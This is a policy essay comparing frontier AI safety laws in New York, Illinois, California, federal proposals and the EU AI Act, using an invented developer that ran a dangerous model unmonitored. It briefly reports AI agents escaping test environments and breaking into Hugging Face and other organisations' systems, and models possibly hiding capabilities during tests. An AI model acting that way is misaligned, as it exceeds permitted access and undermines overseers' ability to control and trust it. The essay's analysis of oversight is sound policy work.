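Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, published by the New York State Senate, repealed the first version and replaced it with a new article. The new law is close to California's act and drops the first version's ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

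In California, a developer must publish a plan describing how it "approaches" each topic, whereas under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A few paragraphs of general principles might therefore pass in California but would be harder to defend in New York.

The larger difference is that the act creates a regulator with staff and money. The office sits within the state's Department of Financial Services and has broad powers to make and enforce rules. Developers pay for it through fees, and it will publish an annual report on AI safety, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The Attorney General can also enforce some of the obligations, according to Davis Polk. If developers publish vague plans, the office may be able to define "in detail" without new legislation.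 It is less clear how far the office could go in judging the safeguards themselves.

A large developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the costs before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* makes the filing valid for two years, or less if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. The filings give the state a list of the companies it is supposed to oversee, which California's act doesn't provide.

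Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the duty arises once they reasonably believe one has happened, even if they aren't certain. BillTrack50 summarises the penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the original proposal had higher fines.

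MultiState also notes that the final act omits whistleblower protections. New York will have a stronger office than California, but it will be less able to count on tips from the people most likely to provide them.

### What Illinois adds

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies California's ten topics almost word for word and includes similar whistleblower protections. It also requires an annual independent audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies as the main difference from California's and New York's laws. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the plan and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

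Each year a large developer hires a third-party auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can limit note-taking. The auditor's report covers whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and how good the developer's internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

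At Fennimore, an auditor would probably ask for the monitoring logs, find a month when the monitor was off, and have to report it as a deviation. The White House Accord also provides for an outside auditor, but that auditor's findings go to a board committee. In Illinois, the public would see the auditor's findings, with some parts redacted. A developer there that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that breaks its plan, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

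The annual audit provides verification that California's act mostly lacks, but it has limits. It may come months after a dangerous model has gone into use. The developer chooses the auditor and can presumably choose a friendlier one next year. The state has a clear right only to the redacted report, although the act requiring the audit shields unredacted copies from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that its drafters expected officials to obtain some. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with that act, and therefore with its own plan. An auditor who thought the plan itself was reckless could say so when reviewing internal controls or making recommendations, but wouldn't have to.

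Illinois requires developers to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which should make companies easier to compare. Like New York, it requires large developers to register and pay for state oversight, and it will publish a list of those that have filed.

California added two separate laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. As debated in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency that also took complaints about them. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. Neither provision would have required developers to hire an auditor.

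Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three state laws together as a de facto national standard because developers release their models nationwide. If that is right, an Illinois audit could also help people in other states, since a developer is likely to run the same model under the same plan everywhere.

### A weak plan, faithfully kept

The main objection to all three laws is that a developer can write a weak plan and follow it. Fennimore, for instance, could replace its monitoring commitment with a statement that engineers "may use monitoring where they judge it helpful", and explain that constant monitoring slowed its research. The danger would be the same as before, even though Fennimore had followed its plan.

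A legal duty to follow the plan may reward developers for promising less. Each precise promise is one more that a developer can be penalized for breaking, so a careful company that slips once could end up in court when a careless company that promised nothing would not. Lawyers will probably advise developers to write less. If many developers take that advice, the duty could make the plans worse and leave legislators with less of the evidence it was supposed to produce.

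Supporters can reply, first, that the laws don't allow an empty plan. In California, a large developer whose plan omits one of the ten required topics hasn't published a "compliant document" and can be fined for that alone. That penalty does little to stop a plan that mentions every topic but commits to almost nothing, though New York's demand for detail should make such a plan harder to write.

A better reply is that the public can see when a plan is weak. Fennimore has to publish its new wording and its reasons, and journalists, employees and rivals can compare the new wording with the old. The company also can't claim to monitor every action when it doesn't, because the ban on misleading statements still applies. If Fennimore cares about its reputation with safety researchers it wants to hire, or with a bank that wants a reliable supplier, this scrutiny may be enough to stop the change.

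Whether publicity works depends on who reads the plan and what they stand to lose. A bank that buys a coding assistant cares whether the model leaks the bank's data. It has much less reason to pay extra for safeguards against a biological attack, since the victims would mostly be other people. Customer pressure is therefore likely to be weakest for the dangers that safety plans are meant to address. Employees may care more, but they can report a breach of the plan more easily than they can report a poor plan. The act would protect an employee who reports a poor plan only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger.

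Singer, Ziosi and colleagues answer instead that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". On this view, weak plans are useful evidence for writing later laws. If legislators can see that three companies monitor their most dangerous models and a fourth doesn't, they can require the fourth to do so, with a working example to copy. The objection then shows that a publish-and-follow duty is incomplete, which its supporters already accept, but gives no reason to prefer having no duty.

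This is a good answer if somebody uses the evidence. New York's office can make rules, but a stronger standard in California would need another act of the legislature. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review each year which models and companies the law should cover, but nobody has to report on whether the plans are any good.

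## The case for government-set safety standards

If Fennimore publishes its weaker plan and follows it, no official in California, New York or Illinois has clear power to reject the plan as inadequate. Some critics think this makes the state laws too weak, however well the states enforce them.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. That is right about the three state laws but too broad overall. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic risks, and Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the US government be able to block models that fall short of high safety standards.

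A developer bears all the expense and delay of a safeguard, while strangers would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to choose weaker safeguards than the public would want. Requiring the company to follow its safety plan doesn't fix this, because the company chooses the safeguards when it writes the plan.

Haykel and Kimball set out six conditions that they think any federal law must meet:

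1. Developers can advise on safety standards but can't set them alone.
2. The standards are mandatory, a government authority has the last word on them, and a named agency penalises developers that fall short.
3. Frontier models go through testing before release and afterwards, and a model with dangerous capabilities needs adequate safeguards.
4. In the most serious cases, the government can prohibit, restrict or pause a model's deployment under a clearly defined procedure.
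5. Independent assessors confirm that developers meet the standards.
6. Federal law displaces state law only narrowly, and not at all unless it meets the other conditions.

ARI wants the government to carry out independent assessments at first because it thinks a market of independent private assessors doesn't yet exist. Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028 and depends on such a market existing by then.

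On 16 September 2026, ARI and 19 other organisations sent Senate leaders a shorter list of demands in a letter (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute, the Institute for Family Studies and five individuals, among them Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored New York's RAISE bill. They ask Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also want mandatory independent evaluation before companies deploy models "both internally and externally", which would cover Fennimore's coding model. They cite that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers. They don't say which agency should write the standards or what they should look like.

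### Four kinds of standard

A legislature could impose a general duty of **reasonable care**. The law would say only that a developer must take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and a court would decide whether it had. Judges have long experience with this test in accident cases. In a well-known American formula from 1947, Judge Learned Hand held that a precaution is due when its burden B is smaller than the probability of the accident P multiplied by the loss L:

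B < P × L

Suppose monitoring a model costs a developer $2 million a month in lost work, and running it unmonitored carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of a $50 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 million a month, so reasonable care requires monitoring. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $500,000 a month and monitoring costs more than it saves. Nobody knows which figure is right, and the two sides in a lawsuit would spend most of the trial arguing about it. Ordinary negligence law already uses a similar test, but generally only an injured person can bring the case. A statute could let the state sue before anyone is hurt.

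An agency could instead write a scale of hazard levels. American laboratories handle pathogens under such a scheme, with four biosafety levels and stricter containment at each. For AI, the agency would define each level by what a model can do and list the safeguards required, much as OpenAI does for its own models with its High and Critical thresholds. If the ability to automate attacks on well-defended targets put a model at level 3, and level 3 required monitoring of all staff use, Fennimore would have broken the rule on the first day its engineers used the model. The company would know its obligations in advance, and nobody in court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster. Someone would still have to decide which level each model belongs to. A developer that classifies its own models has a reason to test them less rigorously, since a model that refuses dangerous requests during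 a test may look less capable than it is.

With **testing before release**, a government agency or a tester it licenses examines each model, and the developer can't release the model until it passes. Aviation works roughly like this. The strength of such a rule depends on what happens if the testers run out of time and whether the rule covers internal use. If the developer may go ahead after a deadline, a model can be released before a slow agency has finished testing it. Fennimore never released its model, so a test required only before public release would have come too late or not at all.

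Finally, an agency could issue **orders to correct** particular failings, as the revised FRONTIER Act in Congress would allow. An official who found Fennimore's monitor off could order the company to turn it on by Friday and fine it if it didn't. The agency would only have to judge the case at hand, and the company could keep using the model while it fixed the problem. But officials have to learn of a problem before they can order a correction, so this power is of little use without inspections or audits. It also requires some test of what counts as a failing, so the choice between a general duty and a detailed scale remains.

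### SB 1047 and the RAISE bill

California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, relied mainly on a duty of reasonable care. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent its model from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties and certain attacks causing at least $500 million of damage. If that risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. Using the model for everyday coding at Fennimore would therefore have been illegal if a court found the risk unreasonable.

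The bill listed four things for the court to consider: the quality of the developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the plan compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison with other companies would have made an unusually weak plan harder to defend, though it would have helped less if the whole industry was lax.

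Wiener softened the bill in August 2024. The amendments replaced a requirement of "reasonable assurance" with one of "reasonable care", dropped a proposed state division for frontier models, and limited the state's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had suggested some of these changes, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should deal with these risks.

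Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. He complained that it singled out models by size and cost, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous while imposing stringent standards on even the basic functions of large ones. He objected mostly to which models the bill covered, and less to having someone other than the developer judge the safeguards. Yet the law he signed a year later still uses a computing threshold and leaves out the duty of care.

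In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE bill that prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from listed causes. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul negotiated a rewrite that removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

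Hochul was partly right that the bill lacked specificity, since developers can't tell from the phrase "unreasonable risk" how much risk is allowed. But the same rewrite created an office with the power to make rules, and that office could have specified what the phrase required. Both legislatures were willing to pass some form of adequacy standard, but in both states the governor rejected it.

### Anthropic's five principles

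In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that in 2023 and 2024 his company could see that AI might become dangerous but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. He argues that rules written then might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic backed only transparency laws, which would produce evidence. By June 2026 he thought there was enough evidence to go further, chiefly because Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in software. He called for an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration that would require frontier models to be tested and could block or reverse the release of those that fail.

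On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

1. *Risk assessment.* A company assesses the risks when it begins training a frontier model and when it begins using one internally, as well as when it releases one. It also discloses serious incidents.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed third parties test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government can block a release, or stop internal training and use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
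3. *Embedded evaluators.* Independent evaluators work inside each frontier company with what Amodei calls "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
4. *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement*, the process by which AI systems build better AI systems. A company would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* The authorities can stop a company from training or deploying a model that passes a set capability threshold if its safety and security haven't kept up, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports.

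The testing and pacing provisions would set a standard for adequate safety and create a power to stop models that fail it, including models that never leave the company. They go much further than SB 53. The speed limit would apply even to a company with excellent safeguards. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Officials could enforce a fixed wait without judging how dangerous a model is, but they would have to decide which models count as "significantly" more capable.

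Anthropic's CEO wants a law because voluntary safety fails if even one company defects. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. He also wants states to stay free to go further in most areas, and he doesn't think complying with AI regulation should exempt a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness.

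The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of this but asks who would decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he worries that a company could technically comply with such rules using a document that reveals little. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one document for SB 53 and another for its own policy. Amodei's outline leaves much of this to legislators, and two of his principles, on testing and pacing, depend on someone deciding what counts as passing.

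Another critic, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, agrees with many of the proposals but says Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". According to Common Dreams, he points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October that would restrict the government's power to block models. An easy test would be for someone to write the strong bill the essay describes and for Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short and that AI progress could still accelerate dramatically under Amodei's plan.

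### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI has also moved in this direction, though its support for giving officials a veto is less clear. The main provision of *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, which it published in June 2026, would require developers to submit each frontier model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, for evaluation before release. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology found that CAISI could not block a model under this plan, whatever the evaluation showed, and that the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline.

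Other provisions might give the evaluation more force. A company that released a model against CAISI's advice could face liability for severe harm, since the blueprint offers no blanket protection from lawsuits, and the government would also consider the evaluations when deciding what to buy. But Khan notes that the blueprint states the liability principle in a single line and never defines "severe risk", a term that several of its duties depend on. CAISI would develop the missing measurement methods with the companies it evaluates.

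OpenAI asked for more as the year went on. In August it urged California to add rules to SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). On 9 September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. This followed incidents in which the company's own agents had gone rogue, and Lehane said that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The proposed requirements included common testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. These gates would be an adequacy standard if officials could block deployment, but closer to the June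 blueprint if developers only had to complete an evaluation.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. They say there is reason to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", and they offer a starting point for shared safety standards. Still, standards that companies merely share would be closer to the White House Accord than to ARI's conditions. Common Dreams judged Amodei's plan for government intervention more detailed, and more explicit about limits, than those of OpenAI and other large companies.

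Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first. Officials would also find it hard to measure whether a model surpasses human abilities, and they would preferably need to do so before it is finished.

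### Can officials judge the safeguards?

Vance's point that officials know less than developers is a stronger objection to government-set standards than to a duty to publish and follow a plan. Checking whether Fennimore's monitor was on is much easier than deciding whether it would catch a model trying to hide its actions. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information they need and so produce rules that are burdensome and ineffective.

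Part of this problem is a lack of staff and access, which money and legal powers can fix. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that, with so few, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. Evaluators inside the companies could see evidence that officials usually lack. A law can also put the burden of proof on developers, so that they have to show why their safeguards work and officials only have to find flaws in the argument.

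More staff won't help where scientists lack agreed ways to measure risk. Khan notes that experts haven't agreed on how to evaluate even cyber and biological capabilities, and that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project conclude that judging models case by case will fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. Common Dreams reports their fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

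Their warning is most convincing for loss of control. An official who approves a model without a sound test may do harm, since the public will worry less and the company will cite the approval in its defence. For cyberattacks, testers can at least give a model realistic targets and see what it breaks into, as OpenAI already does when it assigns its own ratings. An imperfect outside test is probably better than leaving the judgement to a company with a product to sell. An agency can also require basic precautions, such as monitoring and restricted access, even where nobody can measure the danger.

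### Will the standards keep up?

A contributor to Lawfare warns that many bills treat AI as a static, uniform technology, with definitions that may not fit future models. This is a serious problem for a detailed hazard scale. If an agency takes two years to decide what level 3 requires, developers will have replaced their models several times by then. Khan cites a discouraging precedent, a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, the government had still not settled which "critical" incidents companies must report.

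Congress could leave the levels out of the statute and let an agency update them. That would be quicker than passing a new law, but American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and give reasons before they change a binding requirement. Khan defends these steps because open consultation makes it harder for companies to capture the agency, and predictable rules let companies plan. Without these steps, the agency could act faster, but it would be easier to lobby in private.

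A duty of reasonable care stays up to date much better than detailed rules do, because what a careful developer would do in 2028 can differ from what it would do in 2026 without anyone amending the law. The drawback is the vagueness that Hochul objected to, since a company may learn what the duty required only after a court has ruled. A legislature could use both, with detailed rules for dangers that testers already understand and a duty of care for the rest. Fennimore would then face a clear rule about monitoring models that can carry out cyberattacks, and it couldn't escape responsibility for a new danger just because the agency hadn't yet written a rule for it.

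### Who controls the power to stop a model?

A government with the power to block dangerous models can also use it for bad reasons, perhaps because the president dislikes a model's maker or wants a rival to win a contract. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the "single point of failure" in Amodei's plan, according to Freedom Bunker. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. He also expects the largest laboratories to write the rules and use them to keep competitors out.

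Amodei's essay briefly addresses the first danger. He wants officials to follow a "well-defined administrative process" when they block a model, so that they can't make arbitrary or secret judgements. ARI likewise asks for a clear procedure and for penalties that don't depend on "political whims". Officials can still follow a procedure in bad faith, and judges may be reluctant to question a claim about national security.

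The government already uses some of this power without any such procedure. According to Haykel and Kimball, in June 2026 the administration in effect limited Anthropic's freedom to deploy its Mythos-class models, and it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. They call this a "de facto" licensing scheme. A statute with published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal would give companies more protection than Anthropic and OpenAI had that summer, but it would also make the power permanent and more routine to use. Legislators who distrust the agency could limit it to corrective orders for most failings and require a judge's approval to shut a model down, though a dangerous model might stay in use while the judge decides.

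## How the European Union frames the duty

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose models carry systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Unlike California's law, which requires developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, the article that imposes this duty does not mention a safety plan. The plan comes from a voluntary code of practice. Writing one and following it is the usual way for a company to show the European Commission, the EU's executive, that it complies with the Act.

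The difference would affect Fennimore, the invented developer that let 800 engineers use a dangerous model with the monitoring off. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model used only in-house, but this example assumes it does. In California, Fennimore could have escaped liability by deleting its monitoring commitment first. In the EU, deleting it would not help, because officials would ask whether the company had reduced the risk. But breaking the plan is not in itself an offence there. The Commission would have to argue that running the model unmonitored left too much risk, and Fennimore could reply that another safeguard made up for it.

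### Which models the Act covers

The Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and calls them "providers". Under Article 51, a model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It considers factors such as test results, the number of users and the tools the model can operate.

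The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue test. In May 2026, CSIS counted around fifteen models between the two thresholds and three above California's. Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides.

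The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. The harm can be to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", and the definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

### Four duties without details

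Article 53 sets basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training material. Article 54 makes providers from outside the EU appoint a representative there. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. RGPD's *Article 55* gives the wording of the first two in full. The provider must:

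- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The second of these is an adequacy standard, though a vague one. Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk may remain, which tests to run or which safeguards count. According to CSIS, legislators kept the wording broad because the technology was new, choosing a flexible arrangement in which a code would supply the details. Article 56 makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, responsible for getting that code written.

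### The Code of Practice

The code appeared on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers of models with systemic risk. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies and civil society. The cover of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, lists the safety chapter's chairs and vice-chairs, including Marta Ziosi, who later co-wrote the Carnegie report on SB 53. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

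#### The plan and the decision to proceed

The first of the chapter's ten commitments is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety plan that describes in general terms how the company will assess and mitigate systemic risks. METR (2025) reads this as requiring the plan to explain how the company will meet the commitments on identifying, analysing and accepting risk, and on safety and security measures. A signatory also promises to implement the plan and review it at least once a year, and the review must record any occasions when the company failed to follow it. California also requires an annual review, but doesn't require the developer to record such failures.

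Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. It must also look for other risks.

For each risk, the company then says in advance how much it will accept. It normally does this by dividing the risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin. Suppose Fennimore decides that a model becomes too dangerous to release without extra safeguards once it can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. Fennimore might apply the safeguards at 35 per cent, because its testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do.

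A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must stop, add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risks again. The signatory makes the first judgement using criteria it wrote, but it must justify those criteria to the AI Office, which can disagree. California's Attorney General has no comparable role.

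#### The model report

A signatory writes a report on each systemic-risk model before releasing it. The report describes the model, the tests and their results, and the safeguards. It also has to explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning invalid. Fennimore might write that its safeguards are sufficient as long as outsiders can't retrain the model. If someone then stole the weights, the AI Office would know from the report that this reasoning no longer applied.

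Signatories update the report when they have reason to think it is out of date, and reports on the most capable models need an update at least every six months.

#### Outside evaluation

Signatories must test a model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. They can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and still can't find suitable evaluators. If they can't find evaluators, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

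Companies fought this commitment to outside evaluation, arguing that it went beyond the Act. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired one of the drafting groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The companies have a point about the text, since CSIS finds that the Act treats outside evaluation as valuable but does not require it.

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner in charge of technology, described testing by external experts as an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She may have been summarising the code loosely, or the Commission may hold that external testing has become part of the "state of the art" that Article 55 demands, in which case even a company that never signed the code would need it.

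#### Incidents

The code sets a deadline for a first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved in the harm. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Updates and a final report follow.

California has no equivalent of the five-day category, but the category doesn't cover every incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, but that companies may not have to report some future incidents. For example, an agent's escape from its test environment might not count as a serious incident if it does no damage.

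### What officials see and what the public sees

Officials in Brussels receive far more than the public does.

| Document | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | The full text, within five business days of the company confirming it | A summary, if needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| Model report | The full text by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report | A summary of results and safeguards, on the same condition |
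| Incident reports | A first report within 2 to 15 days, then updates | Nothing required |
| Technical documentation | On request | Nothing required |
| Summary of training content | Available to it like anyone else | Always required, under the Act itself |

The condition on the two summaries gives companies a good deal of discretion. A signatory publishes them only "if and insofar as" publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It doesn't have to publish a summary of the report on a model that is as safe as one already assessed. In California, by contrast, a large developer must always publish its plan, with redactions where it can justify them, but it doesn't have to send the state an unredacted copy.

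The third paragraph of Article 55 requires EU officials to treat everything they obtain from companies, including trade secrets, as confidential.

### Signing, half-signing and refusing

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Amazon also signed. When Google signed in July 2025, it warned publicly that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe and might expose trade secrets.

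xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Meta refused to sign anything. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list when the Commission first published it in August 2025. The Commission nevertheless says that most of the relevant providers have signed, in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

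A signatory can rely on the code to demonstrate that it complies with Article 55. The law firm AKD writes in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that this involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But according to the chapter's introduction, adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only a European harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request, would create a legal presumption that a company had complied.

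Refusing to sign the code doesn't remove the duties. A provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor follows a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggests that such companies compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models, since the AI Office will know less about how they work. Meta is in this position for all three chapters of the code, and xAI for the two it rejected.

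The code is therefore voluntary in a limited sense. Meta may show that a different kind of test measures cyber risk better than the code's, and officials should accept it if the evidence is good, but they will use the code as a reference when they judge it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

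The Commission can first demand documents under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can then ask the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. SB 53 lacks these powers to verify compliance and stop a model from being made available.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* include breaching the Act's substantive duties, giving incorrect or misleading information, and refusing access to a model, so a company that obstructs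 regulators can be fined even if its safeguards are excellent.

#### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale, and the other covered copyright and training data.

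According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said the safety questions went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and the copyright questions to about 20. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms. The Commission enclosed guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation and how long to allow for it. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, which may bring it evidence that companies don't volunteer.

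#### OpenAI and Anthropic

The summer's break-ins were the first serious test of the Act. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations.

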